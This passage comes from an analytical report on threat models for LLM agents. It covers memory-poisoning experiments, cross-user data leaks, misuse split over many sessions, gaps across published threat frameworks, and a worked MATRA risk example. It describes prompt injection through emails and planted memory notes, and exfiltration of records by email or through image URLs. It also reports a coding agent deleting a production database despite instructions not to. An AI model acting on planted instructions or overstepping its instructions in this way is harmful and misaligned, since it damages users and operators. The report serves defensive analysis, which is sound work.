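Two studies from 2026 measured each stage of an attack on newer models. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false facts about the user in documents that an assistant had to read, then tested the assistant in new sessions without those documents. In one example, a marketing page makes the assistant store the false fact that the user prefers a brand of drinks.

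An attack of this kind works only if the assistant writes the note, selects it later and acts on it. When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory, it stored 99.8% of the planted notes about preferences and behaviour. A separate program selected the note for 92% of later requests on a related subject. When the note was in the prompt, the model's answers reflected it in 54% of tests. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 50%. Across six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report overall rates of 41% to 74% for related requests and at most 1% for unrelated ones. The mattress note would therefore probably have no effect until the manager asked about beds.

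These results are for planted text that an automated search had refined over many attempts. A simpler attack, a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to store a note only 4% of the time and never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it succeeded in 62% to 79% of tests on the other three companies' models. Promotional notes were among the easiest to plant. The links that Microsoft found also use simple wording, but they might work more often than a fake review because they arrive as the user's own request.

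Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems over long series of tasks. They placed one malicious text in a tool's output during the first session and then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 series in which every task came from the same field, such as banking or travel:

| Memory system | Series with any later effect, plain text | Series with any later effect, refined text | Later tasks affected, refined text |
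|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 44% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 30% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 21% |

Differences in selection explain much of this variation. Graphiti stored the planted text in nearly every series, but it loads short facts about how things are related, and those facts often left out the instruction.

In longer series of up to 60 sessions with tasks from several fields, the planted text had a weaker effect after 30 sessions than in the first ten for four of the five systems. With Letta, it continued to affect around 15% of tasks, probably because Letta supplies a block of core memory in every session. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks. Even then, it affected at least one later task in 45% of the series with Memora.

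These lower figures are probably closer to what a long-standing user would experience, because a long-standing user's memory has more notes to compete with a planted one than a new user's does. Both studies counted sessions and requests, not weeks, so they are better evidence for the mechanism in the mattress example than for its timing.

### Data that reaches the wrong user

Harm can also carry over from one person's session to another's. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's data because of a fault in the software that connected it to a data store. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that the application reused a pool of open connections for many requests. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection received it. The fault, which involved neither an attacker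 nor the model, exposed names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit card numbers over nine hours.

Shared memory is a newer cause of the same kind of leak. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports on MemLeak, a 2026 experiment with invented users. The agent kept everyone's notes in one store, and a search on behalf of one user returned another user's notes. Keeping separate stores, filtering notes by owner, or checking who owns the search results could each prevent this.

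A shared agent can also apply what it learned from one user to another user's task. Yang, Li and colleagues call this "unintentional cross-user contamination" in *No Attacker Needed* (2026). For example, the restaurant manager might tell the hotel's assistant to round all prices up to the nearest ten euros. If the assistant stored this as a general rule, it could later overcharge guests for rooms.

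In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often mixing up users' credentials in an agent's memory leads to harm. They built a memory store from 763 past logins by 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, a search of the store returned another person's credentials. But agents rarely used them, with at most 3 misuses in 60 runs when the stored notes had their usual form.

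The result was very different when So and colleagues designed a test to provoke the error. They replaced the user's credential for one app with another person's, worded as if it were the user's. Seven agents used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's data in up to 43%. In 29 runs, an agent passed the official task-completion check despite acting in someone else's account, so a hotel that tested only whether its assistant finished the job would have missed these errors.

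### Misuse spread over many sessions

A dishonest user can divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. If a hotel reservations clerk asked the assistant for the home addresses of all the regular guests, somebody might notice. The clerk could instead ask for one address per shift, each time saying it was needed to return lost property. After a few months the clerk would have most of the addresses, but a reviewer who read any single conversation would see only a routine request.

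The assistant needs no memory for this, because the clerk keeps track of the plan. In its 2026 tests, Microsoft found that a gradual series of small steps was highly effective and hard to detect, since no single step clearly called for review. Detection required an analysis of the whole session, which most systems lacked. The finding covers steps within one session, so it applies to the clerk's case only by analogy. But misuse over several months should be even harder to detect, because the operator has to connect requests that its software treats as unrelated. An AI service that deletes every request, as Apple's does, can't connect them at all.

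### Why a diagram of one request misses all four

A security team's data-flow diagram of one request to the hotel's assistant might show a message going to the model, a query going to the database and a reply going back to the guest. It would show memory, if at all, as an internal store that the application reads. The diagram would not include the web page that supplied a planted note, because that page was part of a request three weeks earlier. The team could therefore easily treat the store as trusted, as OpenClaw's security policy does with memory files. Limits that apply to one session, such as Chrome's limits on websites, have the same weakness when a note comes from an earlier session.

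The diagram also has only one user, so no arrow could carry another user's data. It therefore leaves out a fault in a connection pool or a rule the assistant learned from a colleague. If the clerk asks for one address, every data flow shown in the diagram works as it should.

The team would find the first three problems if it diagrammed two requests, made by different people at different times, and marked everything that outlasts the first request, including memory, caches, open connections, installed add-ons and shared files. Shared files can carry harm over even when an assistant has no memory feature. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory, and some agents still passed the goals on to later agents through shared files. The team would need to look at one user's requests over months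 to detect the clerk.

Tests of single interactions can also miss harm that appears in later sessions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents with low attack success rates in such tests were still vulnerable when a later, unrelated request triggered planted content. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 attack studies with public materials and 11 benchmarks. Memory was among the most common targets, but threats that persist or develop over a long time received less attention.

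### How well the proposed defences work

The most direct defence against a planted note is to record where it came from. Xu and colleagues give each note a source label, which the model can't edit. A note never has more authority than its least trusted source, and ordinary code enforces this limit before the agent acts. A note from a web page could help the agent find information, but it couldn't by itself justify a purchase, which would need the user's recorded confirmation. When the labels were correct, the check blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in their tests and still allowed actions the user had confirmed.

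This defence would not have stopped the mattress recommendation, because the assistant gave advice rather than taking a risky action. The label could still help if the assistant showed it to the manager next to the advice, and if the label recorded that the request came with a link. If the software labelled everything in the input box as the user's own words, it would give the company's instruction the manager's full authority.

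Warnings in the system prompt are easier to add but less dependable. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an optimised warning reduced Kimi K2.6's storage rate for planted preferences to 6%. After they adapted the attack to the warning, the rate rose to 65%. With the same warning, the rate stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The evidence for separating memory by user is stronger, at least for preventing leaks. In the experiment with shared logins, only separate stores eliminated the exposure of other people's credentials. Microsoft's June article on protecting memory (2026) recommends enforcing such boundaries with ordinary code instead of instructions to the model. But separate stores don't protect against a note planted in the manager's own memory, and they are impractical when colleagues want the assistant to share information among them.

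For shared memory, a simpler measure is to name the owner in each note. When So and colleagues did this, misuse of another person's credentials fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The names have to come from a reliable source, since a wrong name brought back much of the misuse. Adding names also slightly reduced the number of tasks completed when the memory contained no errors, by three to five per model.

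Expiry dates have less direct support. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list freshness checks among the defences for memory, and Microsoft advises developers to recheck a note for relevance, age and tampering each time the application selects it. The fading that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured came mostly from competition with other notes, so it doesn't show that deleting old notes works. If planted notes have most of their effect in the first few sessions, a 90-day limit would come too late for many of them. It would be more useful against outdated notes, such as a guest's old address.

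In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can view and delete individual memories, and a company's security staff can search a log of every update. Bryan and colleagues would also require outside approval or validation for each new memory. Asking the user every time would probably cause the same fatigue as other permission requests. A user could also read a planted note such as "trusts this company on beds" and leave it in place, because it looks much like a real preference.

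Deleting the right note may not be enough either, because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may store a new note about what it did. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, with the refined text, 37% to 63% of the later sessions with planted content in the prompt included a copy stored this way. To remove the mattress company's influence completely, the hotel would need a record linking each note to the earlier notes and messages it came from.

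## What the documents share, where they differ and why

Microsoft's taxonomy has an entry for the mattress company's planted note, but a security team working only from Anthropic's four causes of dangerous actions would have no reason to look for it. The table below compares what 16 documents cover. Five columns show who might cause harm, and three show kinds of harm that a list of attackers can easily miss.

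"Full" means the document gives the threat its own entry, scenario or defence, and "mention" means it refers to the threat briefly or partially. "Excluded" means the document explicitly rules the threat out. "Absent" means none of these applies, even if a broader entry would cover some of the damage. The operator column concerns deliberate harm by the organisation that runs the application or its administrators.

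| Document | Outsider through content | Malicious user | Operator | Provider insider | Supplier | Model misbehaviour | Effects across sessions | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP: LLM list | Full | Full | Absent | Absent | Full | Full | Mention | Mention |
| OWASP: agentic list | Full | Mention | Absent | Absent | Full | Full | Full | Mention |
| MITRE: ATLAS | Full | Full | Absent | Absent | Full | Absent | Full | Mention |
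| NIST: attack taxonomy (2025) | Full | Full | Absent | Mention | Full | Excluded | Mention | Mention |
| NIST: generative AI profile | Mention | Full | Absent | Absent | Full | Full | Absent | Full |
| NIST: request on agent security | Full | Excluded | Absent | Absent | Full | Full | Absent | Mention |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incidents | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Full | Absent | Mention |
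| OpenClaw: threat register | Full | Full | Absent | Absent | Full | Absent | Full | Mention |
| OpenClaw: security policy | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Absent | Excluded | Mention | Excluded | Absent |
| Google: Chrome agent design | Full | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mention | Mention | Absent |
| Google: agent security paper | Full | Mention | Absent | Absent | Mention | Full | Full | Absent |
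| Google: AI reward rules | Full | Full | Absent | Absent | Absent | Excluded | Full | Mention |
| Anthropic: Claude Code auto mode | Full | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Full | Absent | Mention |
| Apple: Private Cloud Compute | Absent | Absent | Full | Full | Full | Absent | Full | Absent |
| Meta: WhatsApp Private Processing | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Mention | Full | Absent |
| Microsoft: agent failure taxonomy | Full | Full | Absent | Absent | Mention | Full | Full | Full |

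Some cells need a qualification. Apple and Meta run their own services, so their staff belong in both the operator and the provider columns. OpenClaw's policy excludes an outsider's prompt injection only if the attack crosses no other security boundary. NIST's request excludes malicious users only when they use an agent for cyberattacks.

Choosing between "full" and "mention" is a matter of judgement. A rating of "absent" is most reliable for short documents, such as Google's post on Chrome, and least reliable for ATLAS and the longer OWASP and NIST documents, where a passing remark is easy to miss.

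### Insiders are the clearest omission

Twelve of the 16 documents fully cover an outsider who plants text for the model to read. Only Apple's and Meta's fully cover dishonest staff at the provider, and 12 don't mention such staff. Dishonest operators get just as little coverage.

Model misbehaviour and effects across sessions are left out less often, with eight documents fully covering each. Most of the catalogues and taxonomies that deal with agents include effects across sessions, but Google and Anthropic don't cover them fully in their designs for Chrome and Claude Code.

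No document fully covers both provider insiders and model misbehaviour. If a hotel manager worries that an employee at the AI company might secretly edit the prompt of the hotel's AI assistant, and also that the assistant might exceed its instructions, they have to read at least two threat models from different organisations.

The documents also leave a topic unmentioned much more often than they explicitly exclude it. The table has 43 absences and 13 exclusions, and 10 of the exclusions come from two documents, OpenClaw's policy and the guidance on control incidents. In most cases, then, readers get no hint that they should look for protection elsewhere.

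### A study of 16 frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, written in March 2026 in response to NIST's request, scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. A framework received 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2.

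OWASP's agentic list had the highest figure, 65.3%. A US Defense Department toolkit and the ATFAA-SHIELD framework followed with 62.2% each, and ATLAS had 52.8%. The lowest figure was 6.2%.

Across all the frameworks, non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340) had the lowest mean scores. Non-determinism means that the same input can lead to different behaviour on different runs, so an agent that passes a test once may still take a dangerous action later. Memory poisoning had the highest mean score (1.578), which agrees with the table in showing that catalogues no longer neglect effects across sessions.

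The abstract adds that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, which cannot be true on the study's own definition. OWASP's list covers 126 of the 193 threats (65.3%), but it would cover at most half of them if it covered at most half of every category. Its mean score for threats to agents' identity was 2.16, and since no score can exceed 3, at least 58% of those threats must have scored 2 or 3.

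The 65.3% figure itself looks sound. OWASP scored 3 on 28 threats, so 65.3% would mean it scored 2 on 98 and 1 on 67. Those scores average 1.798, which matches the reported mean.

Judging by a caption elsewhere in the paper, the abstract was probably meant to say that no category gets meaningful coverage from a majority of frameworks. That must be true of non-determinism, because a mean of 1.231 allows at most 23% of the scores to be 2 or higher. It is unproven for memory poisoning, where a mean of 1.578 allows up to 58%.

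The percentages are a weak guide to how useful a framework is to the hotel. A generative model produced about 1,700 candidate threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, and one certified professional did the initial review before the researchers arrived at a list of 193. The prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed from the risks of a single AI system, which excluded many ordinary threats to one reservations assistant. The list also gives equal weight to very unequal problems, such as stolen credentials and agents that pad their requests for computing power.

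Two further limits affect the comparison with the table. The lowest score is 1, so the scale doesn't distinguish no guidance from minimal guidance. The researchers also cite the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which predates the agent techniques MITRE added that September. The ranking of the frameworks is more credible than the scores themselves, but neither shows how well the frameworks cover insiders, who aren't a separate category among the nine.

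### Who the attacker is in published research

Academic researchers have no product to protect, so we might expect their studies to fill the gaps. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 experiments with public materials, recording what the attacker in each one knew about the system. Thirteen experiments assumed a black-box attacker, five a white-box attacker, and three an attacker with partial knowledge. One covered both black-box and partial knowledge.

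This classification shows how much the attacker knows but not whether the attacker is a stranger, a supplier or an employee. Sixteen of the 22 experiments tested a single agent, and only seven tested a defence.

The review can't show that researchers ignore accidents, because Baek and colleagues selected only experiments that carried out an attack. Lim and Neo's tests of overeager coding agents, for example, could not have qualified. Baek and colleagues also counted misalignment only where someone had induced or implanted it, or could exploit it. They warn that the gaps they found describe their selection, not the whole field.

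Individual papers show more about whom researchers trust. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) treats the infrastructure that runs the language model as trusted, so its threat model excludes a dishonest engineer at the model provider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes three kinds of attacker: an outsider who can plant content, a user with limited access, and someone who compromises a supplier's models, tools or software. The third kind might include an engineer who tampered with the model, but it would not include one who only read customers' messages.

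*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) does count employees, contractors and vendors as adversaries. Their advantage is that they know colleagues' names and current projects, so they can write more convincing messages. The study assumes that nobody can tamper with the agent's memory directly, so an administrator who edited the memory store would be out of scope. Under this threat model, the hotel's clerk is therefore a well-informed outsider, and the model does not consider the clerk's legitimate access.

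Two surveys from June 2026 use wider threat models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include insiders who might copy data, change policies unsafely or abuse the logs. Their defences include approval workflows and separation of duties, under which no employee can complete a sensitive change alone. They also define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) distinguishes between threats from an agent's own flaws and threats from outside attackers, and gives each its own section.

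### Five explanations for the omissions

Many threat-modelling methods begin with an attacker. ATLAS groups its techniques by attackers' aims, and OpenClaw's maintainers adopted the same categories, so both leave out model misbehaviour. Researchers also start from attackers. Moia and colleagues note that a model may reveal sensitive data unintentionally, but their review of 198 papers focuses on attacks and sets general safety concerns aside.

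Cisco's framework is a useful test of this explanation because Cisco set out to combine security and safety. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, the security half starts from 19 attacker objectives and divides them into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The safety half has 25 categories of harmful content. If the hotel's assistant deleted the wrong booking, the accident would have no obvious place in either half, because it would involve no attacker and no harmful text. A method can therefore leave out accidents even when the goal is a complete list.

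But starting from an attacker doesn't explain why insiders are missing, since a dishonest employee is an attacker. Authors may be reluctant to list themselves. A company that named its own engineers as a threat would invite customers to ask how it controls them. The product documents fit this explanation well. Google and Anthropic don't list their own staff as a threat in their designs for agents, while Apple and Meta do in documents meant to show that staff can't read users' data.

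Reluctance is a poor explanation for why the catalogues rarely mention provider insiders, though. OWASP, MITRE and NIST don't sell the products, and neither do most academic researchers, who rarely mention insiders either. A simpler explanation for all of them may be that an outside researcher can plant a web page and watch what an agent does, but can't test what a Google engineer could do with their access. This makes it hard to provide the evidence that MITRE requires for ATLAS.

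Rules for vulnerability reports favour defects that someone can reproduce and fix, so a developer can recognise a threat in one document and decline reports about it in another. OpenClaw's maintainers do this with prompt injection. Google's reward rules exclude hallucinations, although its agent security paper treats an agent's mistakes as a main risk.

Makers also have some choice about which reports they accept. OpenClaw's policy excludes attacks that require write access to memory files, but Google pays for reports of lasting manipulation of an AI system's environment, so a persistent effect can evidently be specific enough for a bounty. Report rules mostly explain the rows for report scopes, and they could influence catalogues only indirectly. A rejected report seldom becomes a public advisory, so it is unlikely to reach the public vulnerability databases that supplied part of OWASP's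 incident data.

Many of the gaps in coverage of effects across sessions arise because the documents analyse one request at a time. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a study of defences for agents, includes contaminated memory among its four attack scenarios, but each test begins with the memory already contaminated. It doesn't test how an attacker's text gets into memory, so a defence that would have stopped the text from being stored gets no credit.

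Other researchers are moving away from this unit. The April survey of agent threats distinguishes attacks that need one interaction from campaigns over many sessions. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, traces an attack from its entry point, through every party whose systems it crosses, to its effect on the whole system. Such an account of the mattress note would begin with the company's web page and end with the hotel's order for forty rooms.

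The last explanation, uneven incident records, could explain why the catalogues give little coverage to insiders, but not why they give little to model misbehaviour. Accidents are well represented in the records, but practitioners ranked them low. If the catalogues simply followed the records, they would cover accidents more.

Incidents with insiders are probably much harder to count. A company can dismiss an employee for reading customers' conversations and tell nobody outside, and the customers may never find out. The change to Grok's prompt was unusual because its effects were public. Such secrecy would help explain why insiders are missing from catalogues that rely on public evidence, although nobody can estimate from public records how many incidents stay private.

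The attacker-first method best explains why the documents leave out accidents. The lack of outside evidence, together with some self-interest, best explains why they leave out insiders. The method and the lack of evidence would lead to these omissions even if every author tried to be honest and thorough.

### The case that the documents divide the work

On a more favourable reading, most of these omissions are not failures, because no document has to cover everything and specialists have already written about insiders and model behaviour elsewhere. Audit standards deal with a company's staff, system cards with how a model behaves, and safety frameworks with the most severe risks from models.

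This division has advantages. An auditor can inspect a company's records and try its controls to tell a customer whether an engineer acting alone can change a system prompt, whereas a threat catalogue can only recommend that check. A system card can report how often a model took harmful actions in a particular test, which is more informative than an entry called "model misbehaviour". If OWASP copied all these findings into its lists, they would be out of date with the next model release.

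The organisations also link some of their work. OWASP maps its 2026 LLM list to NIST documents, ATLAS, its own agentic list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a project with 384 pages of security guidance, contributed to the security standard ISO/IEC 27090 and to a draft standard for the EU's AI Act.

The study of 16 frameworks supports this account more strongly than the paper says. Only five of the 193 threats scored 1 in every framework. The other 188, or 97%, therefore had at least moderate coverage in at least one framework, compared with 65.3% for the best framework alone. Different frameworks also led in different categories. OWASP's agentic list was strongest on tools and identity, the Defense Department's toolkit was strongest on data leakage, and the EU cybersecurity agency's guidance was strongest on timing and monitoring.

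Conventional security guidance also covers some of what AI catalogues omit. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, the most useful controls in the Defense Department's AI cybersecurity guide cover areas such as access, configuration and audit logs, but the guide has none for prompt injection from web pages. Access limits and logs are the usual protections against a dishonest administrator. A hotel that used both this guide and OWASP's lists would have fewer gaps than with either alone.

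### Whether anyone joins the documents for one product

Splitting the threats across documents protects a customer only if somebody combines the parts for the product that the customer uses. None of the five makers in the table whose products have threat models (OpenClaw's maintainers, Google, Anthropic, Apple and Meta) appears to publish a list of all the threats to one product that cites the document covering each threat.

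OpenClaw's maintainers have begun to link their documents, and their register now refers readers to the security policy for excluded reports. Anthropic probably publishes the most material on model behaviour, but someone who read only the Claude Code documents would miss the part in its risk report. Meta's threat model and two outside security reviews explain clearly who can read users' messages but give little information about whether the summaries are correct. Apple's audit doesn't cover the AI's answers either.

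OWASP describes its mappings as linking its list to other security frameworks and weakness catalogues. A developer can use them to find the ATLAS technique that corresponds to prompt injection, but not the system card for the model behind the application or an audit of the company that hosts it.

An audit describes a company and a system card describes a model, but the hotel runs an application built from both. Even good documents can therefore miss threats that arise in the application. If the assistant can open the payroll files, a clerk could use it to get a colleague's salary, even if the provider passes its audit and the model rarely oversteps. Only the hotel could have listed this threat, because no one else knows which permissions it gave the assistant.

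The favourable account therefore holds for the literature as a whole but much less well for individual products. The 43 absences are also evidence against it. If authors were deliberately leaving insiders to auditors, they could easily have said so in a sentence, as OpenClaw's maker did in its policy. Some authors may think the point too obvious to mention. That is reasonable for readers who work in security, but a hotel manager is unlikely to know which other documents to request.

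### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Comparing companies' internal threat models with their published ones would be the most direct test of why the published ones omit insiders and accidents. If the internal versions include them, the omissions come from decisions about what to publish. If the internal versions have the same gaps, the threat-modeling method is a more likely cause. The risk assessments that the Cyber Resilience Act will require could let regulators make this comparison, though perhaps not the public.

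Without any company's help, researchers could test how the choice of method affects a threat model. They could give teams the same description of the hotel's assistant and randomly assign some to work from ATLAS and others to ask only what could go wrong and who would be harmed. If the ATLAS teams found as many accidents as the others, the attacker-first explanation would be much weaker. The researchers would also need to count insider threats separately, because that explanation gives no reason to expect the two groups to differ on them.

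Researchers could also test the favourable account against past incidents. For each event in Kumar and colleagues' registry that involved no attacker, they could collect everything the maker had published about the product before the event. If that account is right, one of those documents would usually have covered the failure, and a customer could have found it from the main threat model. If the warning existed but no link led to it, makers could fix the problem with little work by adding better references. If no document contained the warning, someone would have to do the missing analysis.

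Makers could settle part of the question about report rules by publishing how many reports they reject and why. Many rejected reports about accidents would show that outsiders find such failures and that the rules keep them out of the public record. If there were few, that would suggest that researchers seldom look for accidents, perhaps because nobody pays for such reports.

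## A fuller threat model worked through for one agent

Operators who can't find a document covering every threat to their agent can write their own threat model. MATRA, the method Van hamme and colleagues tried out on OpenClaw, is a useful starting point because it puts attacks and accidents on the same scale.

The example is a realistic but invented deployment. A solo developer runs an online booking platform and uses OpenClaw as an assistant, sending it instructions over Telegram. The agent also answers customers' support emails, runs commands and queries the live database. The website, payment software and reporting dashboard all depend on that database. The sandbox is off, which is the default.

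### From assets to a list of harms

The analysis begins with a diagram of how data moves through the system, which helps identify the assets. Van hamme and colleagues list seven: API credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, the agent's history and memory, the agent software, the database and the platform's users. The users count as an asset because an attacker who controlled the agent could write to them in the developer's name and trick them into giving up their passwords.

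The next step is to choose the threat sources, the people or conditions that could cause harm. Van hamme and colleagues adapt a list from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which has four types:

- adversarial: outsiders, insiders, competitors, suppliers, customers and states, among others
- accidental: mistakes that people make in their everyday work
- structural: equipment or software that fails, for example because of age or a lack of resources
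- environmental: fires, floods, power cuts and similar events

NIST's list covers insiders better than most of the newer AI documents do, with separate entries for trusted and privileged insiders. But it predates LLM agents, and an agent that misreads a request fits neither the accidental type, which covers people's mistakes, nor the type that covers equipment wearing out. Van hamme and colleagues solve this by adding automated processes to the accidental type.

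They keep only the four sources with a credible motive and a way to reach the system: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. Dropping insiders is reasonable for a business with no staff. Suppliers are harder to rule out, since the developer relies on a model provider and on someone else's email plugin. NIST's template has a yes/no column for whether each source is in scope, so an assessor who fills in every row also records the exclusions.

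The developer then rates how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A low rating means limited damage and quick recovery, while a high rating means major disruption and slow or impossible recovery. The developer identifies nine harms and rates eight of them high and one, poisoned memory, moderate.

### How the score is calculated

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks a harm down into the ways it could happen. The harm is at the top, followed by all the objectives an attacker must achieve to cause it, the techniques for achieving each one, and the specific routes in this system, such as a support email with hidden instructions. Van hamme and colleagues take the techniques from catalogues such as OWASP's and MITRE's, which is a good use for a general list.

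Each route gets a likelihood of low (1), moderate (2) or high (3). For an attack, the rating combines how well the attacker's ability matches the skill the route needs with how likely an attempt is to get past the existing defences. For instance, a customer with little technical ability is a moderate match for a route that needs moderate skill. The likelihood of that route is high if nothing blocks it and low if a strong defence does.

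The score for the whole harm takes three steps:

1. For each objective, take the highest likelihood among its routes, because an attacker will choose the easiest one.
2. Take the lowest of these values across the objectives, because all of them must succeed.
3. Multiply the result by the impact, which also runs from 1 to 3.

In symbols, risk = impact × min(max(routes to objective A), max(routes to objective B), …). A high-impact harm therefore scores 3, 6 or 9, so even excellent defences can't bring it below 3.

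### A malicious customer steals the booking records

In the main example, a customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions. The agent reads it, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The attacker has to both manipulate the agent and get the data out.

| Configuration | Manipulating the agent | Getting the data out | Lower value | Risk at high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
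| Default | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sandbox with no network access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sandbox, with outgoing email and links also restricted | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The sandbox stops the agent from uploading the records with a shell command. But OpenClaw's message tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email them. It can also put them in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and Telegram sends them to the attacker's server when it fetches the image, without the developer clicking anything. These two routes therefore stay at 3, and so does the objective.

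To bring the score down to 3, the developer has to limit who can receive the agent's emails and remove from its replies any addresses that contain encoded data. The value for manipulation doesn't change, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

The final score is probably too optimistic for a support agent. The attacker is a customer, so if the list of permitted recipients includes customers, the agent could send the stolen records in an ordinary reply. The developer would also need a rule that an email to a customer can include only that customer's own bookings.

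### An accident with the same database

In the scenario with no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid. The database cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers get false cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

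This harm also requires two things. The agent must write a faulty command, which Van hamme and colleagues rate as moderately likely, and the command must be able to change data, which they rate as highly likely because the agent has full write access. The lower likelihood is 2 and the impact is 3, so the risk is 6. If the agent used a read-only database role, an account that can look up records but not change them, the second likelihood would fall to 1 and the risk to 3. The sandbox doesn't help, because the agent needs access to the database to work.

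A read-only role would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked. As another control, Van hamme and colleagues suggest that the database hold each change until a person confirms it. People often approve dangerous commands without noticing the danger, so the confirmation request should probably show the effect, such as "1,240 bookings, of which 1,100 are paid", as well as the command.

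The developer's workspace also contains a file with credentials for the live database. If those credentials allow changes, an agent whose own role is blocked could use them instead. Under MATRA's rule, this one open route would return the second value to 3 and the risk to 6.

Agents do sometimes look for a way around an obstacle. In April 2026, a coding agent had a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. The volume held the live database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage,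 and the company had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. The MATRA example doesn't include database deletion among its nine harms or backups among its seven assets, so the developer should add both.

### How firm the accident score is

Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as moderate in their impact table. The risk still scores 6 because their method gives each harm the highest rating from any source, and they rate deliberate damage as high. If accidental damage kept its own rating, the risk would be 2 × 2 = 4.

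The other choice is to cap the likelihood of an accident at the rate at which the error occurs, as Van hamme and colleagues do. For an attacker, a moderate match and a high chance of success give a high likelihood. If the same rule applied to the agent's error, the risk would be 9. The cap is logical, because an error can't get past the defences more often than it happens, but it gives accidents a lower score than attacks with the same pair of ratings. The accident's 6 and the malicious customer's 9 are therefore not fully comparable.

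The example also doesn't specify a time period. NIST advises assessors to tie every likelihood to one, such as the next six months. Suppose the agent gets one update in 500 wrong and the developer requests two a day. The chance of at least one faulty update is about 3% in a week (1 − 0.998¹⁴) and 77% in a year (1 − 0.998⁷³⁰). An assessor could therefore fairly rate the likelihood as low for a week and high for a year.

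### Two additional threats

The MATRA example has no insider, and its data theft happens within a single conversation turn. The two threats below add an insider and a delay. They are illustrations, not part of MATRA, and their ratings are guesses.

In one, the developer has hired a part-time administrator to look after the agent. The administrator adds a sentence to the agent's standing instructions that tells it to approve refunds for three named customers, all friends of the administrator, without the usual checks. The administrator has changed no security setting, and the agent is following its instructions correctly. This differs from the attacks in the MATRA example that weaken the agent's security settings, although MITRE did find changes to an agent's configuration to be common in its OpenClaw investigations.

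In the other, a customer's email causes the agent to store a note that this customer's contract allows a full refund at any time. Five weeks later, the customer cancels an expensive booking and the agent pays the refund. This analysis follows the attack through to the payment, whereas the analysis in the MATRA example ends once the agent has stored the note, because the poisoned memory is itself the harm there.

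| | Administrator alters the instructions | Planted memory acts weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | Privileged insider | Malicious customer |
| New asset | The wording of the standing instructions | The accuracy of stored notes, and a record of where each came from |
| New trust boundary | Between the people who can edit the instructions and the running agent | Between the session that stores a note and the session that loads it |
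| Time span | From the edit until someone notices it | From storage until the note expires or someone deletes it |
| Control | A second person approves each edit after testing its effect | Ordinary code blocks any refund justified only by a note from an email |
| Risk without the control | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Risk with the control | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

A planted memory works only if the steps of the attack happen in the right order, which ordinary attack trees don't record. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) adds a connector for steps that must happen in sequence, with the preconditions before the attack itself. This helps here because the developer could interrupt the sequence at any point in the five weeks, for example by reviewing new notes every Friday.

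The time span matters for the administrator too, because the agent may approve improper refunds for months before anyone notices. NIST warns that repeated instances of the same harm can add up to more than the worst single case the assessor rated. A rating of moderate impact for one improper refund could therefore be too low for a year of them.

### A method built for accidents

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety method from fields such as aviation. Like MATRA, it starts with possible harms, but it then examines everything the system is meant to do. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

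1. List the people the system affects, what they value, the losses they could suffer and the conditions that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure: which people and programs direct each process, and what feedback they receive.
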